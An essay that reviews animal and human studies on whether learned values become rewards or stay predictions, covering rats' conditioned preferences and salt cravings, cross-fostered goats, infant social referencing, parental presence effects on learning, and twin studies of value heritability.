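Experimenters can also make the animal dislike the food instead of withholding it. In a 2005 experiment that Rigoli describes, Parkinson and colleagues repeatedly showed rats a visual cue, such as a light, and then gave them sugar water. Next they gave the rats sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them sick, so they came to dislike the sugar water. Finally, the rats could press a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. They kept pressing it, although they no longer wanted the sugar water.

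Rigoli concludes that the light had become valuable in itself and that experience had changed the rats' reward function. This seems too strong. The rats hadn't seen the light since learning that sugar water made them sick, so nothing had yet corrected the light's old value.

Rigoli considers a similar objection and replies that if stored values can never count as part of the reward function, nobody could ever learn a reward. But a stored value could count if it lasted. In the rats, a learned reinforcer kept working for at least a short time after its source lost its appeal, but this doesn't show that the light would still reward them after hundreds of presses without sugar.

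*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) describes two ways an animal could judge a light that has been followed by sugar. A model-free learner stores only a number for how good the light has been, and updates it slowly with experience. A model-based learner remembers that the light leads to sugar and works out what sugar is worth now. Brains seem to do both, so a rat can stop liking sugar and still like the light.

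In a 1980 experiment by Rescorla, animals learned that a light came before food, and then that a tone came before the light. When Rescorla made the food unattractive, they stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. Fear can work this way too. Rats learned that signal A came before an electric shock, and then that signal B came before A. Researchers then presented A without the shock until the rats stopped fearing it, but the rats still feared B.

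A boy might learn to flinch at the word "naughty" because it comes before his father's frown. He may go on flinching long after he has stopped minding frowns. The flinch may be only an old prediction that he has had no reason to revise, though it could easily be mistaken for an independent moral standard.

Rigoli proposes that evolution might favour new rewards because they save thought. Someone who treats money as good in itself doesn't have to work out each time what she could buy with it. But she could save the same effort by storing a prediction that money is useful, which she could then correct if money became worthless.

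### A repulsive lever becomes attractive

In Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, a learned dislike vanished as soon as the animals' bodily needs changed. The experiment used twelve rats and three levers. One metal lever came out of the wall with a sound before a tube squirted water about as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. Another lever was followed by sugar water, and the third by nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

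After at least 50 rounds of training, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage. The rats had never been short of sodium. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt water. The rats immediately approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before. When their sodium levels returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, although they hadn't tasted the very salty water again.

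A model-free value can't explain this, because every experience with the lever had been unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge use a model in which the present state of the body adjusts the learned value:

Ṽ(s) = (r + log κ) + γV(s')

Here s is the appearance of the lever, r is the value the rat has learned for it, and Ṽ(s) is how attractive it is now. The number κ represents the rat's bodily state, and γV(s') is the discounted value of what comes next. In the rat's usual state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the lever keeps its learned value. If r is −2 and nothing of value comes next, the lever becomes attractive once κ is above about 7.4.

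The equation alone doesn't explain why the rats changed their response to only one lever. They must also have remembered which lever signalled salt. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats combined this memory with their present need. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier studies that found something similar with flavours. Rats short of salt drank a bitter or sour liquid that they had previously tasted mixed with salt, even when it no longer contained any.

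This result fits Byrnes's view very well. Rats seem to inherit a fixed rule that makes salt rewarding when they need it and unpleasant when they have plenty. Their dislike of the lever was a learned prediction, and the inborn rule overrode it before they tasted salt again.

Brain recordings in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* support this. Rats' dopamine neurons, which are closely involved in learning from reward, became less active than normal when the rats tasted salty water. After sodium depletion, the same taste made the neurons more active than normal, with higher peaks than the researchers had seen with sugar.

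It is less clear how far the result applies to other things animals learn to like or dislike. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that hunger makes food more pleasant and cold makes warmth more pleasant, but according to the dopamine study, only salt is known to switch completely from punishment to reward, as far as its researchers are aware. There may be no comparable bodily state that would make a child enjoy being scolded.

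### Learning what food is worth

Rats don't always adjust to a new need so quickly. In a 1992 experiment, Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then let some of them eat until they were full. While the lever produced nothing, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. When it produced food again, the full rats soon gave up. They had eaten this food only when hungry, so they had to eat it while full to find out that it was no longer worth the effort. Balleine and his colleague Anthony Dickinson called this incentive learning.

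Salt can work this way too. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats newly short of salt didn't work harder to get it until they had tasted it in that state. In other experiments, where the lever had a distinctive link with salt, rats started pressing more right away. Robinson and Berridge think this link matters because a cue can attract a rat directly, whereas a rat deciding what to work for relies on its memory of how good the result was, and these rats remembered salt only as disgusting.

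So the values that guide an animal's actions can fail to match what it would enjoy now. The rats had learned a prediction of how rewarding the food would be, not an independent standard. They corrected that prediction by eating, and they didn't have to learn to enjoy food when hungry.

People may make the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose a man works for years towards a promotion because his father's praise delighted him when he was young. When he gets it and his father praises him, he feels little. He had been relying on an old memory of how much he enjoyed the praise. If he then loses interest in promotions, his ambition was also a prediction of reward.

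### Goats raised by sheep

The neuroscientist Keith Kendrick and his colleagues found a preference that was much harder to change. They gave 21 newborn lambs to goats and 18 newborn goats to sheep, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* (1998). In a public lecture, *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?*, Kendrick (2002) explains that the fostered animals always had other members of their own species around them, and some also grew up with a sibling of their own species. For comparison, the researchers kept sheep and goats raised by their own mothers in the same mixed groups.

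Lambs usually play and groom themselves less than young goats do. Lambs raised by goats did both more than usual, and young goats raised by sheep did both less. But the fostered animals still called, climbed and browsed on shrubs like their own species.

When the animals were adults, the researchers let them choose between tethered sheep and goats. Fostered males almost always chose to socialise and mate with their foster mother's species. Fostered females chose the two species about equally often. The ordinary animals chose their own kind, although they had known both species from birth, so familiarity can't explain the difference. The fostered animals also preferred photographs of faces from their foster mother's species.

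The researchers then kept the fostered animals with only their own species for at least three years and tested them every year. According to *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001), the males' preferences hardly changed. Within one or two years, the females would mate only with their own species, although they kept some social interest in females of the other species.

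Separation from the foster mother's species doesn't seem enough to explain why the males' preference lasted. A male goat living only among goats never meets a sheep, so he has no chance to revise an old prediction about sheep, just as the girl who avoids the cat never finds out that her father has stopped frowning. But the females were separated from the other species too, and their preferences changed. The males also had years to learn to prefer the animals they lived with. Kendrick says that the males could and did mate with their own species, especially when they had no alternative, but still preferred their foster mother's species when they could choose.

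This experiment is the best evidence here that experience can permanently change what an animal finds rewarding. Contact with the other species is probably a learned reinforcer for these males, but the researchers didn't test whether they would learn something new to get it, such as whether a male goat would learn to open a gate just to see a sheep's face.

Byrnes could reply that the goats inherited a rule to prefer mates who look like whoever raised them, and that they learned only the face from their foster mother. That may be right, but the preference lasted years after the upbringing that produced it. If children's values worked like this, parents could permanently shape them even if the capacity to be shaped was inborn.

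But the young goats' preference for sheep seems to come from the bond between mother and young. The sheep didn't instill it through praise, and mating may be a special case. Kendrick thinks testosterone before birth makes males more susceptible, since castrating them within two days of birth only slightly reduced their preference for the other species. So inborn biology may determine which preferences a mother can influence, and how permanently. The experiment doesn't show that a taste for honesty can become fixed in the same way.

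### Acquired tastes

Kendrick also mentions studies in which sheep learned from their mothers to like or avoid certain foods. Some kept these preferences three years later, although they hadn't eaten the foods since. This shows that they had good memories, but nothing had happened to correct a prediction about the foods.

Chilli is a better test because people who like it keep eating it. The psychologist Paul Rozin found that many people come to like chilli even though its burn is unpleasant at first. If they like the burn itself, experience has reversed what seems to be an inborn dislike, which would be a change in their reward function.

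But the burn nearly always comes with food that people enjoy for other reasons, and often with friends who are enjoying it too, so it could be pleasant only because of the food and company. To rule this out, some chilli lovers would have to eat very bland, very hot food alone for several months. If they still enjoyed the burn at the end, it would be hard to explain their enjoyment as a prediction of a good meal.

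### Goals that people are given

People can start treating something as a reward just because they are told it is the goal. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2021), participants learned which actions to take from unfamiliar images that served as goals. The images could take the place of rewards without a long history of being paired with food or money, and they produced reward-like responses in brain circuits involving dopamine.

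A goal can even reverse which option people look for. Someone looking for the worst dish on a menu can be pleased to find it without wanting to eat it. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, asked people to pick either the best or the worst of several options. How well an option fitted the current goal explained their choices and brain activity better than how rewarding it was. The researchers also found separate brain signals for expected reward.

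Rigoli objects that a person who follows instructions may not value the goal at all, and may instead want to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter. Minsky's student objected similarly that Carol plays with mud only to win her mother's approval. Brain scans can't easily settle Rigoli's objection, because something that merely predicts reward can also produce a reward-like signal. So these experiments may show only that people can learn a prediction in a single step, from words.

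More recent work suggests how a temporary goal might become permanent. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, propose that people at first have to keep a new goal in working memory, the limited set of things they can hold in mind at once, which leaves less room for learning how to reach it. With practice, they form a simpler, "compressed" rule for what counts as success that takes less effort to use. Molinaro and Collins tested this idea in six experiments.

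Similarly, a girl may at first have to remind herself that her mother wants a tidy room, and later see a tidy room as a success without thinking about her mother. She would then have learned a standard through instruction, without needing rewards such as milk or cuddles. But she might still drop it as soon as her mother said that tidiness no longer mattered, in which case the goal would have become automatic without becoming something she wanted for its own sake.

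People also set their own goals, and an inborn reward may influence their choices. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues investigate whether people choose goals on which they expect to make progress. If people are born enjoying progress, they could take up chess, then the violin, then gardening, without acquiring a new basic reward each time.

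### Taking over other people's goals

Rigoli also proposes that people can acquire a reward by watching someone else pursue it, which he calls "imitative incentive learning". The learner works out what another person wants and starts to want it too, without needing praise or food. This resembles Ho and colleagues' idea that a child may benefit from learning to enjoy what healthy adults enjoy.

Rigoli's main example is a 1961 experiment by the psychologist Albert Bandura and his colleagues. Children watched an adult who attacked a doll and was neither rewarded nor punished for it. They were later more likely to attack the doll than children who had seen no such adult. Rigoli suggests that they had adopted the adult's goal of damaging the doll. But they may only have learned that hitting dolls was possible, or that adults didn't seem to mind.

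Other studies found that reading about someone trying to earn money made people try harder to earn money themselves, but only if they already cared about money. The story probably reminded them of a goal they had. Rigoli's own test would avoid this problem. An animal watches another one press a lever to make a light appear, and then gets a chain that produces the same light. If it pulls the chain, it can't just be copying the other animal's movements. Researchers would still need to check that it wasn't just curious about the light.

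### An experiment that could decide

To show that a learned reward is more than a prediction, researchers would have to remove its source and let the learner experience the absence repeatedly. For example, they could pair a light with sugar water for rats, then present the light alone until any prediction of sugar should have faded. If each presentation removes a tenth of the remaining value, 50 presentations leave about 0.5% of the original. The researchers could then test whether the rats would learn a new action to turn on the light, and whether they would keep doing it. They would also need a control group of rats that had never had sugar with the light, in case rats simply like lights.

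If the trained rats kept working for the light much longer than the others, they would have acquired a new reward, but if they gave up at about the same time, they would have learned only a prediction. A similar test for Kendrick's male goats would be to let them live with sheep and goats in conditions where only the goats would mate with them. If a male still preferred sheep after several years, his preference could hardly be a prediction of mating success.

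Neither experiment would show whether anyone can learn a standard for goals, because a male goat may prefer sheep all his life without ever wishing he didn't. We would need a person who tries to get rid of an inborn want because of something she was taught. She would have to keep trying after learning that her teachers no longer cared, and when nobody else would ever know.

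## Whether a caregiver's emotion is rewarding from birth or becomes so

Parents usually teach by letting a child see what pleases and upsets them, and seldom with food rewards such as sugar water. This works only if the child cares how they feel. Cadenas thinks babies learn to care, while Byrnes thinks they are born caring. Both would expect a ten-year-old to enjoy her mother's smile, so the useful evidence comes from babies, who haven't had long to learn, and from young animals, whose experience researchers can control.

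Evidence that babies can read facial expressions doesn't by itself show that they find those expressions rewarding. A baby who took her mother's smile only as a sign that a dog was safe to touch would have no reason to try to earn more smiles.

### Advice at the edge of a cliff

Social referencing is looking at another person's reaction to decide what to do. The best-known test of it uses a "visual cliff", a glass-topped table with a patterned surface underneath. The pattern lies just below the glass on one side and much lower on the other, so a crawling baby comes to what looks like an edge.

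*Maternal Emotional Signaling* (Sorce, 1985) reported four studies of how one-year-olds use their mothers' faces. Babies faced an apparent 30-centimetre drop while their mothers silently held a joyful or fearful expression. Babies generally crossed when the mother looked joyful and stayed put when she looked afraid.

Sorce and his colleagues chose this height because babies in a pilot study had paused at the edge and looked at their mothers, as if unsure. Later work with real drops suggests that 30 centimetres is clearly risky for most crawlers of that age. If so, most babies might have stayed put anyway, and the effect came mostly from the joyful face encouraging them to cross. Each baby also had only one trial, and about 40% of each group dropped out, perhaps because it is upsetting to see your mother's face freeze.

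I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment* describes a version of the experiment with a drop of only a few centimetres. Nearly three quarters of the babies never looked to their caregiver for advice. Those who did look and saw a fearful face crossed anyway.

A mother's fear didn't discourage babies on the shallow cliff, though it should have done so there too if it simply hurt, as a slap does. The babies seem to have taken it as advice and ignored it when they could judge for themselves. This fits Ho and colleagues' view that people treat praise and blame as messages. But a mild punishment might also have no visible effect on a baby who is confident and wants to get across.

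Babies also take cues from strangers. *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve-Month-Olds' Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration* describes an experiment by Mumme and Fernald, who showed babies films of actors reacting to objects and then let the babies play with the same objects. Twelve-month-olds avoided an object that had upset the actor, but ten-month-olds didn't.

The twelve-month-olds can't have been afraid of annoying the actor, because she wasn't in the room. Anger at another person seems to work differently. In Repacholi and Meltzoff's study of babies who "eavesdrop" on one adult's emotional reaction to another, the babies ignored an adult's earlier anger once she had left or turned her back. They had apparently learned that she might get angry again, not that anything was wrong with the object.

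### What babies can do before their first birthday

Babies tested on the visual cliff have already been watching their mothers' faces for a year. Some of the skill of responding to an adult's expression appears much earlier. Three-month-olds' brains respond more strongly to an object if an adult looks at it fearfully, according to *Young Infants' Neural Processing of Objects Is Affected by Eye Gaze Direction*.

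Vaillant-Molina and Bahrick (2012), in *The Role of Intersensory Redundancy in the Emergence of Social Referencing*, showed babies of five and a half months films of a woman reacting happily to one moving toy and unhappily to another. Only babies who could both see and hear her noticed which emotion went with which toy. A silent face wasn't enough at this age, although it was all the one-year-olds on the cliff had.

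*Social looking, social referencing and humor perception in 6-and 12-month-old infants* (2014) examined how babies reacted after looking at a smiling parent during a funny event. Six-month-olds were more likely to smile at the parent, while twelve-month-olds were more likely to smile at the event. So a parent's smile seems to please babies, or at least to get a smile back, before it affects what they think of anything else. Cadenas and Byrnes could both accept this order, since six months is long enough for babies to learn to associate smiles with milk.

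The late appearance of social referencing doesn't show that babies learn it, because things that aren't learned, such as teeth, can also appear late. *The Development of Emotion Understanding in Infancy* (Ruba, 2019) describes a continuing debate over whether emotion understanding is innate or develops slowly through language and social experience. Many studies suggest that babies can tell happy faces from angry ones, but few have tested what babies think the faces mean.

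### Teaching babies what a face means

In the early 1990s, the leading theory held that babies are "prewired" to read their parents' emotions. Gewirtz and Peláez-Nogueras (1992) argued in *Social referencing as a learned process* that babies learn this skill. If they were right, researchers should be able to teach it to babies who don't yet have it.

Pelaez, Virues-Ortega and Gewirtz (2012) tried this with eleven babies, aged four and five months, and their mothers. Each baby could reach for an unfamiliar object while her mother looked either joyful or fearful. During training, reaching had a pleasant result if the mother looked joyful and an unpleasant one if she looked fearful. The researchers alternated phases with and without these consequences. This ABAB design compares each baby with herself, so a difference that comes and goes with the training is unlikely to result from her getting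 older.

All the babies learned to reach when their mothers looked joyful and to hold back when their mothers looked fearful. Once reaching no longer had the consequences each expression had signaled, the babies stopped responding differently to the two expressions. This suggests that they had learned to predict from their mothers' faces what reaching would bring.

Even gestures with no natural meaning can work as signals. Pelaez, in *Discrimination learning processes in infancy*, describes another experiment, in which mothers of 18 babies aged six to nine months touched their own faces in particular ways. The babies learned to take cues from these gestures as they might from a smile or a frightened look.

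These experiments show that ordinary learning is enough to make a face informative to a baby. They don't show that babies normally come to read faces this way, and Pelaez and colleagues are cautious about extending their result to natural conditions.

The results from Pelaez and colleagues also don't show that a smile can become a reward. The mother's expression came before the baby reached, and it signalled what would happen if she did. Behaviourists think that when a baby looks up at her mother, the mother's expression can both reward her for looking and signal what to do next. But Pelaez and colleagues measured reaching, not looking. To test whether the expression was rewarding, they would have had to give the baby something new to do whose only benefit was making her mother smile.

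They also always paired the joyful face with the pleasant result. An interesting follow-up would train other babies the opposite way, so that reaching is pleasant when the mother looks frightened and unpleasant when she looks happy. If faces start out as arbitrary signals, like the gestures, both groups should learn equally fast. If the second group learned more slowly, the faces could have an inborn meaning, or the babies could have learned their meaning from four months of living with a mother who was usually nice when she smiled.

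### What is there before any lessons

Newborns pay special attention to faces. In *Attachments of Infants and Animals*, Minsky quotes a finding that four-day-olds look longer at their mother's face than at a stranger's, unless a scarf hides her hair and the outline of her head. They react to the overall shape of the head, and don't tell faces apart by their features for another two or three months. Minsky suggests these early abilities may serve mainly to get the mother attached to the baby.

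Babies' interest in faces probably isn't learned, but their preference for the mother must be, since no gene could specify her hairstyle. Babies can also look at something without enjoying it. A review by Bayet, Pascalis and Gentaz (2014) reports that babies of six or seven months are drawn to fearful faces, which it attributes to attention. Babies presumably don't enjoy fearful faces more than happy ones. The review largely leaves open how far babies respond to the emotion in a face at all.

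Better evidence of an inborn reward comes from what young animals do to stay close to their mothers. Harlow's infant monkeys clung to a cloth figure even when a wire one fed them. Newly hatched geese can feed themselves, but they still follow their parents and make distress calls when separated from them. Minsky writes that young children separated from their mothers first protest, then despair, and finally seem to lose interest. After a reunion, they may insist on staying close to their mothers for weeks.

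So closeness seems to be rewarding without first being associated with food. We don't know whether a mother's smile is also rewarding without learning, since it could become rewarding because cuddles follow it.

### When a parent's presence changes the lesson

In some young animals, the mother's presence can reverse what they learn from pain. Santiago, Aoki and Sullivan (2021), in *From attachment to independence*, review the research on rats. Very young pups learn to approach a smell that researchers have paired with pain. As pups mature, pain begins to raise their level of corticosterone, a stress hormone. The hormone allows the amygdala, a brain region important for fear, to link the smell with danger, and from about ten days old the pups learn to avoid it.

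For a few days after that, what they learn depends on whether their mother is there. If she is, her presence keeps the hormone from rising, and the pups again learn to like the smell. Stephanie Moriceau and Regina Sullivan showed this in 2006 by pairing the smell of peppermint with electric shocks. Berman, in *Mama's boys are braver*, asks whether the mother's smell might have masked the peppermint. That could explain why the pups didn't learn to fear the peppermint, but they could hardly have learned to like it without smelling it.

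Santiago and colleagues see this as a way of seeking the caregiver. A pup needs its mother to survive, even if she is sometimes rough, so it is better off attached to the smells around her than afraid of them.

*Parental presence switches avoidance to attraction learning in children* (Tottenham, Shapiro and colleagues, 2019) looked for a similar switch in people. Young children learned that one shape came with an unpleasant sound and another with silence. They then chose between two doors marked with the shapes. According to Nursery World's *What research tells us (the science bit)*, children who had learned this without a parent present consistently chose the door with the silent shape, while those who had learned it with a parent present had a "modest, yet significant" preference for the other door.

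For children to choose the noisy shape, the parent must have changed the effect of the noise itself, because the pleasure of having a parent there would add equally to both shapes. If that pleasure is worth 1 and the noise subtracts 0.3, the silent shape is worth 1 and the noisy one 0.7, so the child should still prefer the silent one. Perhaps a parent is more comforting when something unpleasant is happening, just as salt is more rewarding to a rat that lacks it. Or the noise may have made that shape more interesting, and children who had felt safe may have been more willing to explore it.

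Abramson, Callaghan and colleagues (2024) began to look for the mechanism in young people's brains in an exploratory study, *The effects of parental presence on amygdala and mPFC activation*. PsyPost's *Parental presence linked to reduced fear activation in children's brains* reports that fear-related activity was lower when a parent was there. That resembles the effect in rats, but less fear isn't the same as attraction.

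### Is this Minsky's gate?

Minsky knew of no brain mechanism for his gate, but the rats have something that resembles half of it. The kind of learning that takes place in them depends on whether their mother is present, and researchers know which hormone is involved.

The other half doesn't match, because Minsky's second input is praise or blame, whereas the rats felt pain and the children heard a noise. If the same switch applied to scolding, Carol would like mud more after her mother scolded her. The rats and children also learned to like a smell or a shape, which is much simpler than deciding that a goal is shameful. The experiments compared a parent's presence with absence, but testing Minsky's theory also requires comparing a pleased parent with a displeased one.

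Another rat experiment comes closer to this. In *Freezing suppression by oxytocin in central amygdala allows alternate defensive behaviours*, researchers trained mother rats to fear a smell, then exposed pups to it alongside their frightened mothers. When the pups later met the smell alone, they froze. A mother's presence therefore doesn't always make pups like what they smell, since they learn to fear a smell that frightens her.

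This closely resembles the effect of the mother at the visual cliff, and the pups still feared the smell when they were alone. They needn't have been born understanding fear, because they may have reacted to a scent or a movement that is unpleasant in itself. But a history of milk and warmth can't easily explain the result. If the mother's presence were only a sign of good things, a smell the pups met while she was there should have become more attractive.

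### What babies know about being looked after

Minsky's gate has to recognise the right person. Rat pups may do this by smell, and human babies might learn that certain faces come before relief. In *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?*, Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025) think babies understand more than this. They contrast two accounts of what a crying baby understands. In one, she has learned that when she screams, a face appears and she feels better, but she has no concept of "mom" or "me". In the other, she understands, as an adult would, that her mother is a larger and more capable person who looks after her without expecting anything in return.

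Thomas and colleagues argue that babies are closer to the second picture before they can use language. They call this an "intuitive theory" of care, meaning everyday knowledge that lets people interpret what they see without formal teaching. A caregiver uses greater power for the benefit of the weaker person, whereas a dominant person uses it for his own benefit, and friends return each other's favours.

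Researchers measure how long babies look at events, on the assumption that babies look longer when something surprises them. In one experiment, a hand repeatedly reaches for a ball and ignores a toy bear. The researchers then swap the toys. From five months, babies look longer if the hand reaches to the same place and grasps the bear than if it reaches to a new place and grasps the ball. They seem to have understood that the person wanted the ball. They don't react this way when a mechanical claw does the reaching.

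Babies also have expectations about relationships. In one study, eight- and nine-month-olds watched a cartoon character jump up and down. A second character copied it, and a third did something else. When a barrier later blocked the first character's way, the babies looked longer if the third character cleared it than if the imitator did, which suggests they expected the imitator to help. Thomas and colleagues report that babies also distinguish intimate relationships from merely friendly ones, and expect different things of large and small characters when one is in distress.

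If this is right, a one-year-old may know who looks after her, and may have some reason to trust that person's frown over a stranger's. That would make the information in a frown more useful, and it could give Minsky's gate a better cue than a familiar smell. But a baby can expect one cartoon character to comfort another without caring what either thinks of her. And even eight-month-olds have received a great deal of care, so they could have learned what it looks like. Thomas and colleagues only speculate that this knowledge is the same across cultures.

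### A mother with a movable face

The attraction to faces and soft contact seems inborn, and so does the effect of a mother's presence on learning in rats. Babies must learn which face is their mother's, and they can learn what an expression predicts. It is still unclear whether babies enjoy a smile before it has led to anything else they enjoy, and Cadenas and Byrnes disagree about this.

A variation on Harlow's experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would raise infant monkeys with cloth mothers whose faces could look friendly or threatening. Milk and warmth would always follow the friendly face for half the monkeys and the threatening face for the rest. The monkeys could then press one button to see the friendly face and another to see the threatening one, but neither button would ever bring milk or warmth.

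| If a friendly face is | Which face they work for at first | Which face they work for after many sessions |
|---|---|---|
| rewarding from birth | the friendly one, or the one that came before milk | the friendly one |
| only a sign of milk and warmth | the one that came before milk | neither |
| able to become a reward through experience | the one that came before milk | still the one that came before milk |

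The result in the first row would support Byrnes, and the result in the third would support Cadenas. The second would mean that a baby loves smiles because it predicts that kindness will follow, and that this prediction stays true because parents keep being kind. A mixed result is also possible, since monkeys might be born with a mild liking for friendly faces that experience can strengthen or reverse.

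The experiment would be hard to justify, because it means taking infant monkeys from their mothers. Minsky quotes Bowlby's conclusion that even a single six-day separation can have noticeable effects on a rhesus monkey two years later. Researchers could instead test whether human newborns will turn their heads to make a stranger smile, before they have seen many smiles followed by milk. But a newborn who mostly sees the outline of a head may not notice the smile, so her failure to turn would be weak evidence that smiles aren't rewarding from birth.

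## Whether upbringing leaves a lasting mark on values

However parents' approval comes to matter to their children, parents have many years to use it. If they instill standards through approval and disapproval, siblings should grow up with more similar values than strangers do. To some degree they do, but siblings also share genes. *Parent–Child Value Similarity* (2020) describes four reasons a mother and daughter might share values: the mother may influence the daughter, the daughter may influence the mother, they may share genes that affect them both, or similar surroundings may have shaped them both.

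### Separating genes from the home

Twins help researchers separate these explanations. Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest analysis divides the differences between people into three parts. Heritability, A, is the part associated with genetic differences. The shared environment, C, is everything other than genes that makes children from the same home alike. The unshared environment, E, covers everything else, including different friends, luck and careless answers to the questionnaire.

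Identical twins have all of A and C in common, and fraternal twins have half of A and all of C:

r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = ½A + C

Here r is the correlation between twins, which is 0 if their scores are unrelated and 1 if one twin's score perfectly predicts the other's. Suppose researchers ask twins how much they value obedience and find a correlation of 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. The difference, 0.20, is half of A, so A, the heritability, is 0.40. That leaves 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05 for the shared environment and 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 for the unshared environment. In this example, growing up in the same home accounts for only 5% of the differences in how much people value obedience.

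Adoption studies measure the effect of the home more directly, because an adopted child gets her genes from one couple and her upbringing from another. If the values of unrelated children raised in the same adoptive home correlate at 0.05, the shared environment accounts for about 5% of the variation in those values.

### What twin studies find for values

In *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published twin studies of human values. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. The shared environment generally had weaker effects, and the unshared environment contributed to every value.

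In *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016) studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. They gave the twins short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be in charge and tell others what to do, and asked "How much like you is this person?" Many of the twins' parents answered too, which let the researchers estimate how much parents' values affected their children's, apart from the genes they had passed on.

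On average across eight values, genes accounted for 26% of the differences between children, and the non-genetic influence of parents' values accounted for 1%. Another 7% came from other experiences that the twins shared, such as having the same friends. The unshared environment accounted for 65%, or about half after the researchers corrected for unreliable answers.

Studies of other groups give a less uniform picture:

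| Age | What researchers measured | Genes | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Openness to change, in Israeli twins | 0% | 19% |
| 7–11 | Average of eight values, in German twins | 26% | 8% |
| Adolescence, as recalled by adults | Religiousness | 12% | 56% |
| About 33 | Religiousness | 44% | 18% |

The first row comes from *Values in Middle Childhood*, in which Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam tested 174 pairs of twins. Genes accounted for 29% to 47% of the differences in the other three groups of values they studied. In *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, Knafo and Spinath found heritabilities of 34% and 49% in 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. The unshared environment and error accounted for the rest.

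The religiousness figures, from a study quoted in Discover's *Heritability of religiosity*, fit Byrnes's belief that the effects of parenting fade when children grow up. But the figures for adolescence rely on adults' memories, and twins who went to the same church every Sunday may remember themselves as more alike than they were. The findings on the German children are stronger evidence against the view that parents instill values, because the parents' influence was hard to detect even while the children lived at home, when it should have been strongest.

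### How much a small percentage can hide

These percentages understate parents' influence because they are based on squared effects. In Kandler and colleagues' data on children, parents had some influence on how much their children valued security, which includes staying healthy and safe. A mother who valued security one standard deviation more than average raised her child's score by 0.10 standard deviations, and a father by 0.13. (A standard deviation is a measure of the typical spread between people.) If both parents valued security this much, their child would score 0.23 higher on average, yet parents' values accounted for only 4% of the differences between children.

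The simple twin formula can also go wrong. For benevolence, or caring about the people around you, the correlation was 0.50 for identical twins and 0.17 for fraternal twins of the same sex, so the formula gives a shared environment of 2 × 0.17 − 0.50 = −0.16, which is impossible. Kandler and colleagues attribute this to genes that have an effect only in combination. Fraternal twins rarely inherit the whole combination, so they are less alike than the formula assumes, which can hide a real effect of the home.

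*Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* gives an example, not about values, in which comparing identical and fraternal twins put heritability at 0.56. When researchers added adoptive families and other relatives, the estimate fell to 0.33, and cultural transmission accounted for 0.27 of the variation. The first estimate was higher partly because identical twins had more similar surroundings than fraternal twins did. Kandler and colleagues avoided some of these problems by including parents, but they still had to assume either that gene combinations didn't matter or that twins shared no relevant experiences beyond their parents' influence.

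### Harris and Miller

The psychologist Judith Rich Harris concluded in the 1990s that parents within the normal range have little lasting effect on what their children are like. She thought children learn how to behave outside the home mainly from groups of other children.

Byrnes largely accepts her conclusion about parents. In his guide *Heritability*, he points out that adoptive siblings grow up with similar rules about screens, similar schools and the same parents losing their tempers, yet as adults they are hardly more alike in personality than strangers. If any of these things strongly affected adult personality in a consistent direction, it should have made them more alike.

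The evidence for Harris's alternative is weaker. Byrnes cites a review by Turkheimer and Waldron of measurable differences between siblings' experiences, including in their friends and in how their parents treated them. None had an effect distinguishable from zero. Friends may still matter in ways that are hard to measure, but a large unshared environment doesn't show that they do.

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory gives genes too small a role. Shard theory holds that people build their values out of experience and simple inborn rewards. Twin studies find that genes affect political attitudes, religiousness and much else that people care about, and Miller argued that a theory of where values come from must account for this.

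### Learned values can be heritable

Byrnes thinks we should expect values to be heritable if people learn them through an inborn reward function. Suppose one girl is born finding admiration thrilling and another finding it only mildly pleasant, but neither is born with an opinion about careers. The first tries acting, loves the applause and comes to value fame, while the second tries it and loses interest. If the first girl has an identical twin raised in another family, the twin will probably discover that she loves applause too. A twin study would find that valuing fame is heritable, even though each girl learned her values from experience.

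Genes can also affect values without affecting rewards. A reader of *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* pointed out that someone whose genes make him small and weak has more reason to learn to fear aggressive people, because they are more dangerous to him. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that despises and neglects red-haired children. Genes for red hair would then correlate with low IQ scores, but only because of how people treated those children.

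Miller's evidence counts against the idea that differences in upbringing explain most differences in values, but not against the idea that people learn their values. Shard theory can accommodate the evidence if people's inborn rewards differ.

### What a small shared environment rules out

In a twin study, the shared environment includes only influences that make children from one home alike and different from children in other homes. A lesson that every family teaches equally well doesn't create differences between families, so the study can't detect it. Nearly every child in a German village learns German from the people around her. A twin study of the village would find no effect of the home on native language, because there would be no differences to explain.

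Kandler and colleagues found that children and parents gave benevolence similar average ratings, 4.8 and about 4.6 on a six-point scale. Both groups rated power lowest, at 2.4 for children and mothers and 3.0 for fathers. The researchers suggest that parents may teach all children that kindness matters more than power. But the shared ranking could also be inborn, and the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

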